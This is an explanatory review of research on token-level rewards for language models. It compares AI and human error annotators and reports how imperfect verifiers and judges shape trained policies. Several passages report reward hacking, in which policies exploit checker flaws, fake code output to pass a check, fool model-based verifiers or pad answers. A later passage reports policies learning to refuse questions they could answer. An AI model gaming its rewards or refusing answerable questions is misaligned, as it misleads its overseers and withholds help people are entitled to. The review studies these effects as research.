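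Each method had only one training run per setting, so any single comparison could be due to chance. These runs lasted 100 steps, compared with 150 in the main ADRS experiments. They were also unstable. For example, the method AgentOPSD reached 60% on ALFWorld by step 35, stayed below 5% from step 45 to step 70, and finished at 79%. Self-distillation took longer to train than GRPO in 112 of the 120 comparisons.

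None of the ten methods reproduces Cursor's, but OCSD uses similar information. Its teacher is given what the environment returned over the next two turns, which would include an error such as "Tool not found". OCSD averaged 49.5, almost the same as GRPO.

Another of the ten methods, GRPO+OPSD, is an accidental control. The implementation that Zhong and colleagues tested reinforces the student's own tokens with a constant weight, so the teacher's scores have no effect on that update. It still had the highest success rate at all three model sizes on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, ahead of every method that used the teacher's scores.

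## Temporally coherent reward models: token rewards without token labels

Some methods learn token rewards from whole-response preferences alone, without a teacher, critic or annotator. If answers with "1989" are consistently preferred to answers with "1987", the comparisons contain enough information to identify the year as the problem, even though nobody marked it. That information is hard to extract because an ordinary reward model gives a usable score only at the last token.

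### An early attempt with attention weights

A reward model computes attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the final score. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) used these weights to divide the score among the tokens, with almost no extra computation. The shares add up to the original score, so the best policy stays the same.

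In single-turn dialogue, dividing the reward among tokens by attention weight gave an average reward of 6.55 during training, compared with 5.78 for ordinary PPO. Dividing it equally gave 6.44, so most of the gain came from spreading the reward and little from the attention weights. The weights mattered more in a task of writing positive film reviews, where the average was 8.32 with attention weights, 7.21 with ordinary PPO and 6.60 with equal shares.

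The main flaw is that every token's reward has the same sign as the whole response's, because attention weights are never negative. If an answer scores 2 and a false date in it gets 30% of the attention, the date's reward is +0.6.

### A reward model that forecasts its final score

Nikulkov, at Meta, changed the training of the reward model itself. In temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), the score after each token should equal the final score that the response can expect from there:

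$$r_k = \mathbb{E}[\,r_K \mid x, y_{\le k}\,]$$

Here $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the score at the last token. The architecture and the preference pairs stay the same, and only the loss changes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_K^w - r_K^l) + \sum_{w,\,l}\Big[0.1\sum_{k}(r_{k-1}-\bar r_k)^2 + 0.01\sum_{k}(r_k-\bar r_K)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the usual preference loss for a preferred response $w$ and a rejected one $l$. The other two apply to both responses. One pulls each score towards the next, and the other pulls it towards the final score. A bar marks a target that is held fixed during training, so these terms change only the earlier score. Value models in reinforcement learning train on the same two kinds of target.

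Scores can still drop suddenly at an error even when training pulls neighbouring scores together. Suppose half the responses continue "The Wall fell in" with "1987" and end at a score of −1.5, while the other half continue with "1989" and end at +2.5. The two terms pull the score after "in" down in the first half and up in the second, so it settles at the average, 0.5, and then drops by 2 at the wrong year.

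### Five scores and five token rewards

A token's reward is the score after that token minus the score before it, with an empty response scored as zero. The scores in this table are invented.

| Token | Score so far | Change | This change plus all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| Wall | 0.4 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| fell | 0.5 | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| in | 0.5 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1987 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

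Unlike attention shares, the changes can be positive for some tokens and negative for others in the same response. They add up to the final score, so padding adds no reward unless it raises that score.

The last column shows the result of crediting each token with its own reward and all later ones. Most terms in that sum cancel, leaving the final score minus the score before the token. This is a response-level reward with a good baseline, and "in" gets the same penalty as the wrong date. The penalties on "in" average out only over many responses. To locate the error within a single response, the training algorithm must credit each token with only its own change in score, as CAPO does.

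A forecast also differs from a judgement of correctness, because a true statement that often comes before mistakes lowers the expected score and so gets a negative reward. Labels estimated from sampled continuations have the same weakness.

Forecasts do have an advantage over quotations when a response omits something, because there is no text to quote. Nikulkov found that the score often jumps at the token that ends the response, since until then the policy could still add something right or wrong. A forecast can therefore penalise the policy for ending a response without a necessary warning.

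### How well the forecasts work

Nikulkov trained reward models on about 72,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often each model picked the preferred response, first from the complete texts and then from only the first half of each.

| Base model | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% / 48.0% | 78.2% / 73.6% | 84.2% / 63.5% |
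| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% / 52.3% | 79.8% / 75.3% | 86.5% / 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% / 51.1% | 84.4% / 79.8% | 92.5% / 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% / 60.1% | 82.6% / 78.3% | 93.6% / 88.9% |

The implicit models follow *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) and score a response with the same log-ratio as DPO. This log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so training on whole responses also produces a score for every partial one. With the smallest base models, the implicit models did better halfway through a response, but they were worse at judging complete responses at every size.

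A reward model may pick the winner from half a response by its tone or formatting, without finding an error. Some of what TCRM learned was specific to its data. A Llama model trained on Skywork picked the winner halfway through the response 84.6% of the time on Skywork, but only 58.0% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

Individual examples look more like error detection. When a list of Fibonacci numbers had 10 where 8 belonged, the score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. When the question was the capital of Italy and the answer was "It is Rome", the score fell during "It is" and mostly recovered at "Rome".

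On *ProcessBench*, where experts marked the first wrong step, TCRM with Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 of 44.9 without training on step labels. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on Qwen2.5-72B's step labels had a similar score of 46.5, although the base models and data differ. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, also trained on step labels, scored much higher, at 73.5. But step labels don't guarantee a good result, since two other models trained on them scored only 28.4 and 26.6 with the same Llama base as TCRM.

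To get the 44.9, Nikulkov trained TCRM on mathematical solutions labelled by whether the final answer was correct. When trained on the Skywork preferences instead, TCRM scored 23.7. Nikulkov then applied Chan and colleagues' attention method to the mathematical TCRM, and the method scored 24.7. The same network therefore located errors much better through changes in its score than through its attention.

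### Cheaper PPO, but no test of the token rewards

In PPO, one frozen TCRM can both score the finished response and act as the value model. This reduced peak GPU memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A version with a small trainable adapter for the value model did not improve the policy. Gemini 3 Pro preferred its answers in 33.7% of 1,000 comparisons, against 34.3% for ordinary PPO.

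These experiments gave a reward only at the last token and did not use the changes as token rewards. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both set to 1, the frozen model's advantages are those in the last column of the five-token table. Nikulkov suspects that single-token changes may be too noisy to train on and suggests adding them up over sentences or steps. Whether using the changes as rewards improves a policy is still unknown.

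### Se-DPO: credit from the policy's own changes

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, dispense with the separate reward model too. In DPO, each token has an implicit reward, $\hat r_t = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how far the policy's probability for it has moved from the reference model's. Ordinary DPO adds these rewards up with equal weight. Se-DPO gives each token a credit $c_t$:

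$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in w} c_t\hat r_t - \sum_{t \in l} c_t\hat r_t\Big)$$

A very small network sets each token's credit from the magnitude of $\hat r_t$ and the reference model's entropy at that token. A large magnitude suggests that the token matters to the preference, but it may be noise where the entropy is high. The credits in each response average 1.

Suppose three tokens in a preferred answer have implicit rewards of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20. If credit were proportional to the size of the reward, they would get credits of 0.25, 0.25 and 2.5, and training would push the third token up ten times as hard as the others. If that token were a false date, the policy would assign it a high probability sooner. Se-DPO can't discourage an error in a preferred answer because credits are never negative. The policy's earlier changes also determine where it changes next.

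The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The first two tests measure win rates against versions of GPT-4.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Credits fixed early in training | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO added only 7% to training time in a test with a smaller model. Its answers on AlpacaEval were a fifth longer than DPO's, but it still led by 47.4% to 38.2% after a correction for length.

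The MT-Bench score is more worrying because it fell below the untrained model's. In a second run, with different preference labels, Se-DPO scored 9.6 for writing but 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this. The credits may have strengthened whatever style the preferences favoured at the expense of correctness, but it's hard to tell because the paper doesn't break down DPO's scores by category.

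Zhao and colleagues argue that credit must keep changing because the important tokens change. In a separate run, only about a third of the tokens in the top 20% for credit early in training were still there at the end. But the fixed credits in the table come from about 4% of the way through training, when the policy had barely changed, so their weak result doesn't imply that fixed labels from a good annotator would do as badly.

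### Is a token the right unit?

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) doubts that finer rewards are always better. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and a single token rarely carries enough meaning for such a judgment. Preferences between whole responses are also noisy, and splitting them among individual tokens can concentrate the noise on a few of them.

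The method first estimates each sentence's influence on the reward by deleting a word from the sentence and scoring the response again with an ordinary reward model, up to three times per sentence. It then divides the reward among the sentences using a bargaining formula meant to keep important ones from getting too little. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits. As with attention weights, the shares are never negative, so training still encourages a false sentence in a good response.

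The clearest evidence for the argument comes from training at a high learning rate. Training rewards fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run with both attention-based credit and *SCAR* (2025), which divides the reward by estimating what each piece of text adds to the score. S2T-RLHF remained stable. Chen and colleagues present this as a single illustrative run. At normal settings, the training objective fluctuated less on average with S2T-RLHF, but the reported spread was larger than the differences between methods.

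The comparisons of answers don't clearly show that sentences work better than tokens. In GPT-4o-mini's evaluations, the full method, which uses both levels, beat a sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4% and a token-only version by about 49% to 42%. With a reward model as the evaluator, the full method again beat both, but its margin was wider over the token-only version. Rescoring the altered sentences takes a lot of compute, and each training step took 82% longer than in ordinary PPO, compared with 13% for attention-based credit.

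### What an annotator can still add

Nikulkov argues that annotators are expensive and often proprietary, and that the quality of their labels is limited by how well they can pinpoint good and bad passages. The cost argument applies more to CAPO, whose annotator critiques every solution during training, than to Text2Grad, whose annotator labels a dataset in advance.

Token rewards learned without an annotator can still depend on another model's judgments. Zhao and colleagues built their preference pairs by having a reward model rank five responses to each prompt. A token method trained on such pairs inherits the ranking model's biases, and as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, dividing a reward among tokens can't correct a bias in it. If the preferred answers tend to sound confident, for example, the word "definitely" will raise the forecast.

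A person could notice that rise, and Nikulkov recommends looking for unexpected changes to debug reward models. But the forecast, like a gradient score, comes without a reason. The drop during "It is" could reflect a sensible preference for short answers or a quirk of the dataset.

Preferences also can't supply facts that the people or models comparing the responses didn't know. If they never noticed that "1987" was the wrong year, it won't lower the score, however well the reward model forecasts. An annotator with web search could find the mistake.

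No study appears to have compared the two approaches on an equal budget. Yuan and colleagues came closest, plotting accuracy against the computation needed to collect data and train each model. One version of their implicit model needed about 39 times less computation than Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained with step labels, and was slightly better at picking correct solutions. Adding step labels to an implicit model brought no further gain. But these labels all came from sampled continuations, which Yuan and colleagues describe as noisy, rather than from an annotator that had read the steps.

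## JuICE and other tests of AI labels against human ones

Papers on token-level feedback support their labels in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some measure how well a smaller model reproduces the annotator's labels. For example, Yoon and colleagues report that TLCR's discriminator matched 81.4% of GPT-4's labels. Some ask people whether the labels are right, and others train a policy on the labels and measure whether it improves. Only the comparison with people tests the labels themselves, because a smaller model can reproduce the annotator's mistakes and a policy can improve for reasons unrelated to where the labels were placed. That comparison is hard to do well because two people who notice the same error rarely mark the same words.

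### Scoring marks that only partly overlap

Suppose a human annotator reads "The Berlin Wall fell in 1987 after dividing the city for decades" and marks "fell in 1987", while a model marks "in 1987 after dividing the city". Both marks include the wrong date. They share two words and together cover seven. The table shows the model's score against the human annotator under three rules.

| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
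|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Intersection over union above 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An exact match requires identical boundaries. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, gave partial credit instead, counting characters rather than words:

$$P = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{|a\cap h|}{|a|}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\frac{|a\cap h|}{|h|}$$

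Here $A$ is the set of the model's marks, $H$ is the set of human marks, and $|a \cap h|$ is the length of the overlap between a mark and its counterpart. The model's mark is six words long, the human mark is three, and they share two words, so precision is 2/6 and recall is 2/3. Intersection over union divides the shared length by the total length the two marks cover, which gives 2/7, or 0.29. Researchers then choose a threshold and count any pair above it as a full match.

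The generous rule makes sense for testing whether a model detected an error. But if the model's mark were used as a reward, it would penalise six words when only "1987" is wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect benchmark score with a token-level precision of 17%. The human mark also includes two correct words.

Some agreement also happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

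where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two people each approve 90% of sentences, they will agree on 82% even if they choose at random. An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5. Kappa needs a fixed list of items to label, such as the numbered steps in *ProcessBench*, and freely chosen spans have no such list. For spans, Kasner and colleagues also report gamma, which pairs up the two sets of marks as well as possible and then penalises differences in position and category.

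The usual baseline for all these scores is how well two people agree. An F1 of 0.4 is poor if people reach 0.8 on the same text, but as good as a second human annotator's if they reach only 0.4.

### Cultural errors in four countries

*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark from KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, focuses on errors that local readers notice. It has 1,050 responses to requests for stories, ideas and practical advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh, written in English or the country's main language. Three models wrote the responses, and another corrected their grammar so that simple slips wouldn't dominate. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two native speakers then independently marked cultural and linguistic errors in each response. People reviewed all the marks except their own, and the researchers kept only the 7,470 errors that every reviewer accepted.

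Some are plain mistakes, such as a wrong word or a degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer. Others take more interpretation. One story set in Indonesia treats the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, although many Indonesians associate it with spirits and death. Another response lists the country's minority religions but leaves out Catholicism and Confucianism.

The researchers then tested ten models on two tasks. In span detection, a model read the request and the whole response, then marked the errors in one paragraph at a time. In sentence classification, it read the same material and answered only whether a given sentence contained an error. A marked span counted as matching a confirmed error if their intersection over union was above 0.2. The table gives precision, recall and F1 for six of the models.

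| Model | Detecting spans | Classifying sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 / 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.53 / 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 / 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.39 / 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 / 0.58 / 0.46 | 0.60 / 0.46 / 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 / 0.36 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.24 / 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 / 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.73 / 0.25 / 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 / 0.23 / 0.29 | 0.61 / 0.13 / 0.21 |

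The sentence-level scores indicate that the models mostly overlooked these errors altogether, rather than marking them in the wrong place. If vague boundaries were the main difficulty, scores should have risen sharply when a model only had to judge a sentence. The best F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.57, but Claude Opus 4.7's fell. Precision rose for all ten models, partly because a mark no longer had to land in the right part of the sentence, while recall fell for eight of them.

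Accuracy can be high even when a model misses most errors. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 85% of sentences correctly but missed three quarters of the faulty ones. The published scores imply that about 18% of sentences contained an error, so approving every sentence would have been about 82% accurate.

Recall in span detection varied widely with the kind of error. The next table shows its range across the six models with the best F1 scores.

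| Kind of error | Recall |
|---|---|
| Explicit language mistake | 36–72% |
| Wrong cultural fact | 38–69% |
| Wrong connotation | 25–55% |
| Too broad or too narrow a generalisation | 28–47% |
| Missing cultural context | 19–31% |

Missing context was also the hardest category when models classified sentences, with recall between 10% and 31%. So omissions are hard to detect even when the annotator doesn't have to choose which words to mark.

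The researchers built a fact checker that extracted cultural claims from each sentence and looked them up with Google Search, but its F1 was only 0.12. In 2,122 sentences, the search results supported a claim even though the answer key marked an error. One response correctly defined *han*, a Korean concept of collective grief, but tied it to mourning at funerals, which is much too narrow.

Adding definitions and examples of each kind of error to the prompt for Gemma 4 31B helped a little, raising recall from 34% to 39% but lowering precision from 60% to 52%.

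### Approving a mark is easier than finding an error

Reviewers in the *JuICE* project accepted 84% to 93% of the models' marks, depending on the country, language and model. They accepted 64% to 87% of the marks made by another person. Text2Grad's human ratings of 82% to 94% came from a similar review of marks the reward model had already made.

High approval doesn't mean that models annotate better than people. Almost half of the errors that people marked required interpretation, compared with 39% of those marked by Gemini 3 Pro and 24% of those marked by GPT-5.1, and plain mistakes are easier to confirm. Approval also doesn't measure how many errors an annotator missed. No model in the tests found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked.

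The answer key distorts the scores in two directions. Gemini 3 Pro marked an average of 4.9 errors per response and GPT-5.1 marked 3.3, while people marked 2.3. The key therefore contains many errors of the kind that models tend to mark, which raises recall. But the key isn't exhaustive, and a valid mark missing from it counts as false, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision of 0.46 is probably an underestimate.

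In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of review for single steps taken by AI agents. The agents handled retail customer service or data analysis, and models critiqued every step they considered faulty. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then judged 1,131 of these critiques.

| Annotator | Critiques | Right step, sound reason | Right step, poor reason | Nothing wrong with the step |
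|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Which column matters depends on how a developer uses the critique. For a penalty, the critique only has to identify the right step, so 84% of GPT-OSS-120B's critiques at high effort would be usable. For a written hint like Cursor's, the critique must also give a sound reason, which leaves 58%. More reasoning improved both precision and recall, cutting false alarms from 187 to 68 and raising the number of faulty steps found from 266 to 362.

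The data scientists judged only the steps that a model had flagged, so the number of errors that every model missed is unknown. Qwen3-235B had the best precision but found only 216 faulty steps, so it missed at least 146 of the 362 that GPT-OSS-120B found.

The data scientists agreed well with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two annotators, was 0.78 on the runs that all three reviewed. They only had to choose one of three verdicts for a given step, and they could see how the run turned out, whereas the models saw only what came before. Even so, each run took them 20 to 30 minutes.

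### Human marks are often wrong too

Kasner and colleagues compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with human annotators on three tasks: finding errors in short texts that models had written from data about weather, football or phones, finding errors in translations, and finding propaganda techniques in news articles. The best F1 scores were 0.33, 0.26 and 0.14, respectively. When marks didn't need the right category to count, the scores rose to 0.46, 0.37 and 0.34.

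People did little better by this measure. On the texts written from data, all six models had a higher F1 with the crowdworkers than two crowdworkers had with each other, even though the crowdworkers had passed a qualifying test that only 22% of applicants passed. Experts marked the propaganda, and no model agreed with them as closely as they agreed with one another.

The researchers then inspected some of the marks in the texts written from data. They judged 48% of the models' marks fully correct, compared with 45% of the crowdworkers'. Another quarter of the models' marks identified a real problem but were only partly correct or had the wrong category. The sample included equal numbers of model marks from every category, so difficult and rare errors count for more than they would in practice.

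Only 24% of the characters in the models' correct marks overlapped a human mark of the same category. A model's precision can therefore be low partly because it marked real errors that the human annotator didn't. o3-mini's precision was 0.39, but when the researchers inspected 18 of its marks, they rejected none and couldn't decide on three. They rejected 8 of the 18 marks they inspected from Llama 3.3.

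Some models also marked far too much. Professional translators found nothing wrong with 66% of the translations, but Llama 3.3 left only 6% unmarked and GPT-4o only 7%. Training on labels from these models would penalise parts of almost every correct translation.

Asking the models for a reason with each mark made little difference to their agreement with people. DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 0.25 with reasons and 0.24 without, and Llama 3.3's was slightly higher without. In the Text2Grad experiments, removing the reasoning and critique made the trained policy worse at coding. The two results are compatible because the first measures agreement with people and the second measures the policy's performance, on different tasks.

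The models' clearest advantage is their price. Crowdworkers' labels for 1,000 texts cost about $500, while o3-mini's cost $3.60.

### Thirty correct penalties and thirty false ones

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, of which 50 are bad, and an annotator has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.5. The annotator marks 60 tokens as bad, but 30 of them are fine, and it misses 20 of the bad tokens.

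Half of the penalties are wrong, but if the marks were placed at random, 95% would be. A single score of −1 for the whole response would penalise all 950 good tokens. If the annotator's mistakes are random, a bad token gets an average label of −0.6 and a good one about −0.03. The difference is 0.57, compared with 1 for a perfect annotator. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect verifiers, gives the same factor for whole-response rewards, where random errors multiply the training signal by 1 minus the rates of the two kinds of error, which here is 1 − 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.57.

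If the thirty false penalties instead all fall on the same harmless phrase, such as "in most cases", training discourages that phrase more strongly than it discourages the real errors.

An AI labeler's error rate can also differ between groups of responses. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) distinguishes verifiers that are equally noisy in every language from those whose noise varies by language, because only the second kind pushes training harder in some languages than in others. In *JuICE*, average recall for errors that need interpretation was 7 percentage points higher when responses about Indonesia were in English than when they were in Indonesian. Penalties based on such labels would correct these errors more often in the English text.

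### When a missed error does more harm than a false one

Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall for Text2Grad. This holds only if training neither encourages nor discourages unmarked tokens, and if another signal, such as a final reward, can still penalize the errors that the labels miss.

But many algorithms subtract an average from the reward. In the 1,000-token example, with −1 for marked tokens and 0 for the rest, the average reward is −0.06. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Applied across these tokens, this gives each marked token an advantage of −3.96 and each unmarked one +0.25. The 20 missed errors are therefore slightly reinforced, by the same amount as correct text. If the annotator gives +1 to everything it approves, the missed errors earn the full reward.

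The greater danger is that the policy learns which errors go unnoticed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models to add and subtract decimals, with flaws deliberately built into the program that checked the answers. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a certain formatting mark, the policy stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as one trained with a perfect checker.

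Accepting wrong answers, which is equivalent to an annotator missing an error, did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy's accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so you can't predict the outcome from an annotator's recall before training. These rewards were for whole answers, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with token labels.

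Real checkers make this kind of mistake too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that gaps in a program's tests cause one-sided errors, rewarding wrong code on every attempt. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Qwen3 8B learned to code from another model's verdicts. Its score peaked at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The smaller verifier accepted a larger share of faulty programs, but each score comes from a single run, so this may not explain the difference.

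False penalties do more harm when the penalised text has no good substitute. Egashira and colleagues' policy could easily do without one formatting mark, but a program won't work without a necessary line, and medical advice may be unsafe without a warning. Precision and recall don't reflect these differences, because a missed fatal dose counts the same as a missed clumsy phrase.

### Labels that people can't reproduce can still help

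CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected human labels and trained a policy with them in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. People read pairs of long answers that Llama 3.1 8B had written from restaurant reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles or research papers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as that an answer was factually wrong, misrepresented its source, repeated itself or felt incomplete.

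The 277 annotated answers contain 1,303 disliked passages and only 145 liked ones, with an average of 3.8 reasons each. The paper's count of highlighted words works out to about 79 per passage, so these labels are much coarser than token labels.

Marking passages took annotators little extra time. They spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers when they marked passages and chose the better answer, and 419 seconds when they only chose the better answer. Most of the work is reading the answers carefully, which both tasks require.

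Four people annotated the same 100 items. They agreed moderately about which answer was better (kappa 0.47), but hardly at all about exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the differences in marking aren't real disagreement, because a person who leaves a passage unmarked might still accept someone else's mark. In the reviews for *JuICE*, people accepted most of the errors that another person had marked, which supports this argument.

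To use the labels, CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama rewrite each answer one disliked passage at a time, then trained it to prefer each version to the one before. In comparisons by human evaluators, the resulting policy had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a policy trained on people's choices between two answers. The 169-point gap corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The evaluation used only 40 prompts, and the true gap could plausibly be from 4 to 247 points.

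The larger number of training pairs doesn't explain the gain, because training on the same number of pairs as the other policy still gave a rating of 1620. However, there was no control in which Llama rewrote randomly chosen passages, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depended on people choosing the right ones.

Egashira and colleagues cite experiments in mathematics where model-based verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but produced worse policies, because the policies learned to fool the model-based verifiers. A labeler that agrees with people on existing text may therefore still mislabel the text that a policy writes later in training.

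The TLCR, Text2Grad and CAPO papers all report better policies, but none includes independent human error marks on the text the AI annotator labeled. CH-Wang and colleagues have the human marks and the trained policy, but they haven't yet tried a model as the annotator. Replacing the human marks and reasons with a model's, while keeping the rewriting and training the same, would measure how much of the 169-point gain an AI annotator can deliver.

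## Blind Spots Travel: what a trained model inherits from its judge

A wrong label does far more damage if the policy repeats the mistake on new prompts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how much carries over when rewards are given for whole, short answers. The judge's mistakes about single answers mostly affected only the questions where they occurred, but its habit of rejecting correct answers to one kind of question also affected the policy's answers to new questions of that kind.

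### Learning when to say "I don't know"

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if it didn't, while "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only when the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. There were 814 runs. A typical run used GRPO to train the model on 750 questions for 120 steps, then tested it on about 750 others.

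The graders included an answer key and five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted many wrong answers, and the policies learned to answer almost every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. At the "strict" setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers, and at the "matched" setting, it accepted as many as the answer key did.

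A strict threshold can make a judge reject correct answers. For Llama's answers, the strict setting put the Qwen judge's threshold at about 0.98. The judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

### Verdicts on single answers stay with their questions

Policies memorised wrong answers that a judge had rewarded. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions but only 3 points on new ones. In a control, the grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted about 84% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions and about 35% on new questions, the rate expected by chance.

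Correct verdicts carried over little better. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with its untrained version, which sampled 32 answers to each question. The untrained version abstained on the questions where its answers agreed least, and it abstained as often as the trained policy did. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points above it. The grader's knowledge corrected about one new answer in a hundred. The policy can't consult the grader on a new question, so it has only its own confidence and whatever it has learned about kinds of question.

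### Eleven rejected capitals

One set of training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 correctly, but the Qwen judge at its strict setting rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained policy on 270 former states that were not in the training data. Llama could name 187 of these capitals before training, and afterward it refused to name 98% of those 187. It still gave nearly all the capitals of present-day countries.

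The judge's pattern of rejections explains only part of this loss. Yue and Vance also trained Llama with the answer key plus random rejections, so that it abstained about as often overall. This version abstained on 54% of the same capitals.

To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, they replaced the judge with a fixed table of its rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve.

| Copied verdicts | Rejected out of the twelve | Known former-state capitals Llama refused |
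|---|---|---|
| Mistral judge, strict | 0 | 31% |
| Mistral judge, strict | 4 | 85% |
| Mistral judge, strict | 12 | 97% |
| Qwen judge, matched | 0 | 5% |
| Qwen judge, matched | 12 | 90% |

Each row averages only two or three runs, but every run with all twelve rejected lost more capitals than any comparable run with none rejected.

The gap between former and present-day states was also wider in the policy than in its judge. The judge based on OLMo rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

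Real judges caused less consistent damage at the matched setting. Llama refused 42% of the questions about former-state capitals with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, but only 3% and 7% with the other two judges tested. Individual runs with the Qwen judge ranged from 10% to 68%.

### Why accuracy and abstention rates hid the loss

At the strict setting, policies trained by judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same overall rate of abstention. The judges changed which answers were withheld but had little effect on how many. In the matched experiment, rejecting the twelve answers eliminated most of a category, yet it lowered the policy's average reward only from 74.1 to 71.4 and barely changed how often the policy abstained.

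A majority vote of the five judges didn't help. At the same strictness, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the policies refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. The judges came from different developers, but they tended to reject the same correct answers.

Training changed how often the policies answered but left most of their knowledge of the capitals intact. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name after training with the strict Qwen judge.

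### Patterns that carry over

Yue and Vance put different grader errors on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Rewarded an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rewarded wrong answers that other judges rejected | 9% |
| Rejected correct answers in a strict judge's own pattern | 17–27% |
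| Rewarded long answers | 67% |
| Rejected most correct answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

The trained model picked up the grader's errors when they depended on something visible in the question or the answer, such as the answer's length. Training with a grader that usually accepted wrong answers of five or more words made the model's answers to new questions longer in all 8 runs. In the TLCR experiments, padding came from adding up token rewards, but here the grader's bias toward longer answers was enough to lengthen them.

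An inherited habit can also be useful. The OLMo judge led Llama to answer one dataset in full sentences, and Llama correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously gotten wrong.

These results all come from short answers and small policies trained with a KL penalty. Yue and Vance tried to extend the test to open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections there didn't concentrate in any category, so there was no blind spot for a trained model to inherit.

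### Would token labels spread a bias further?

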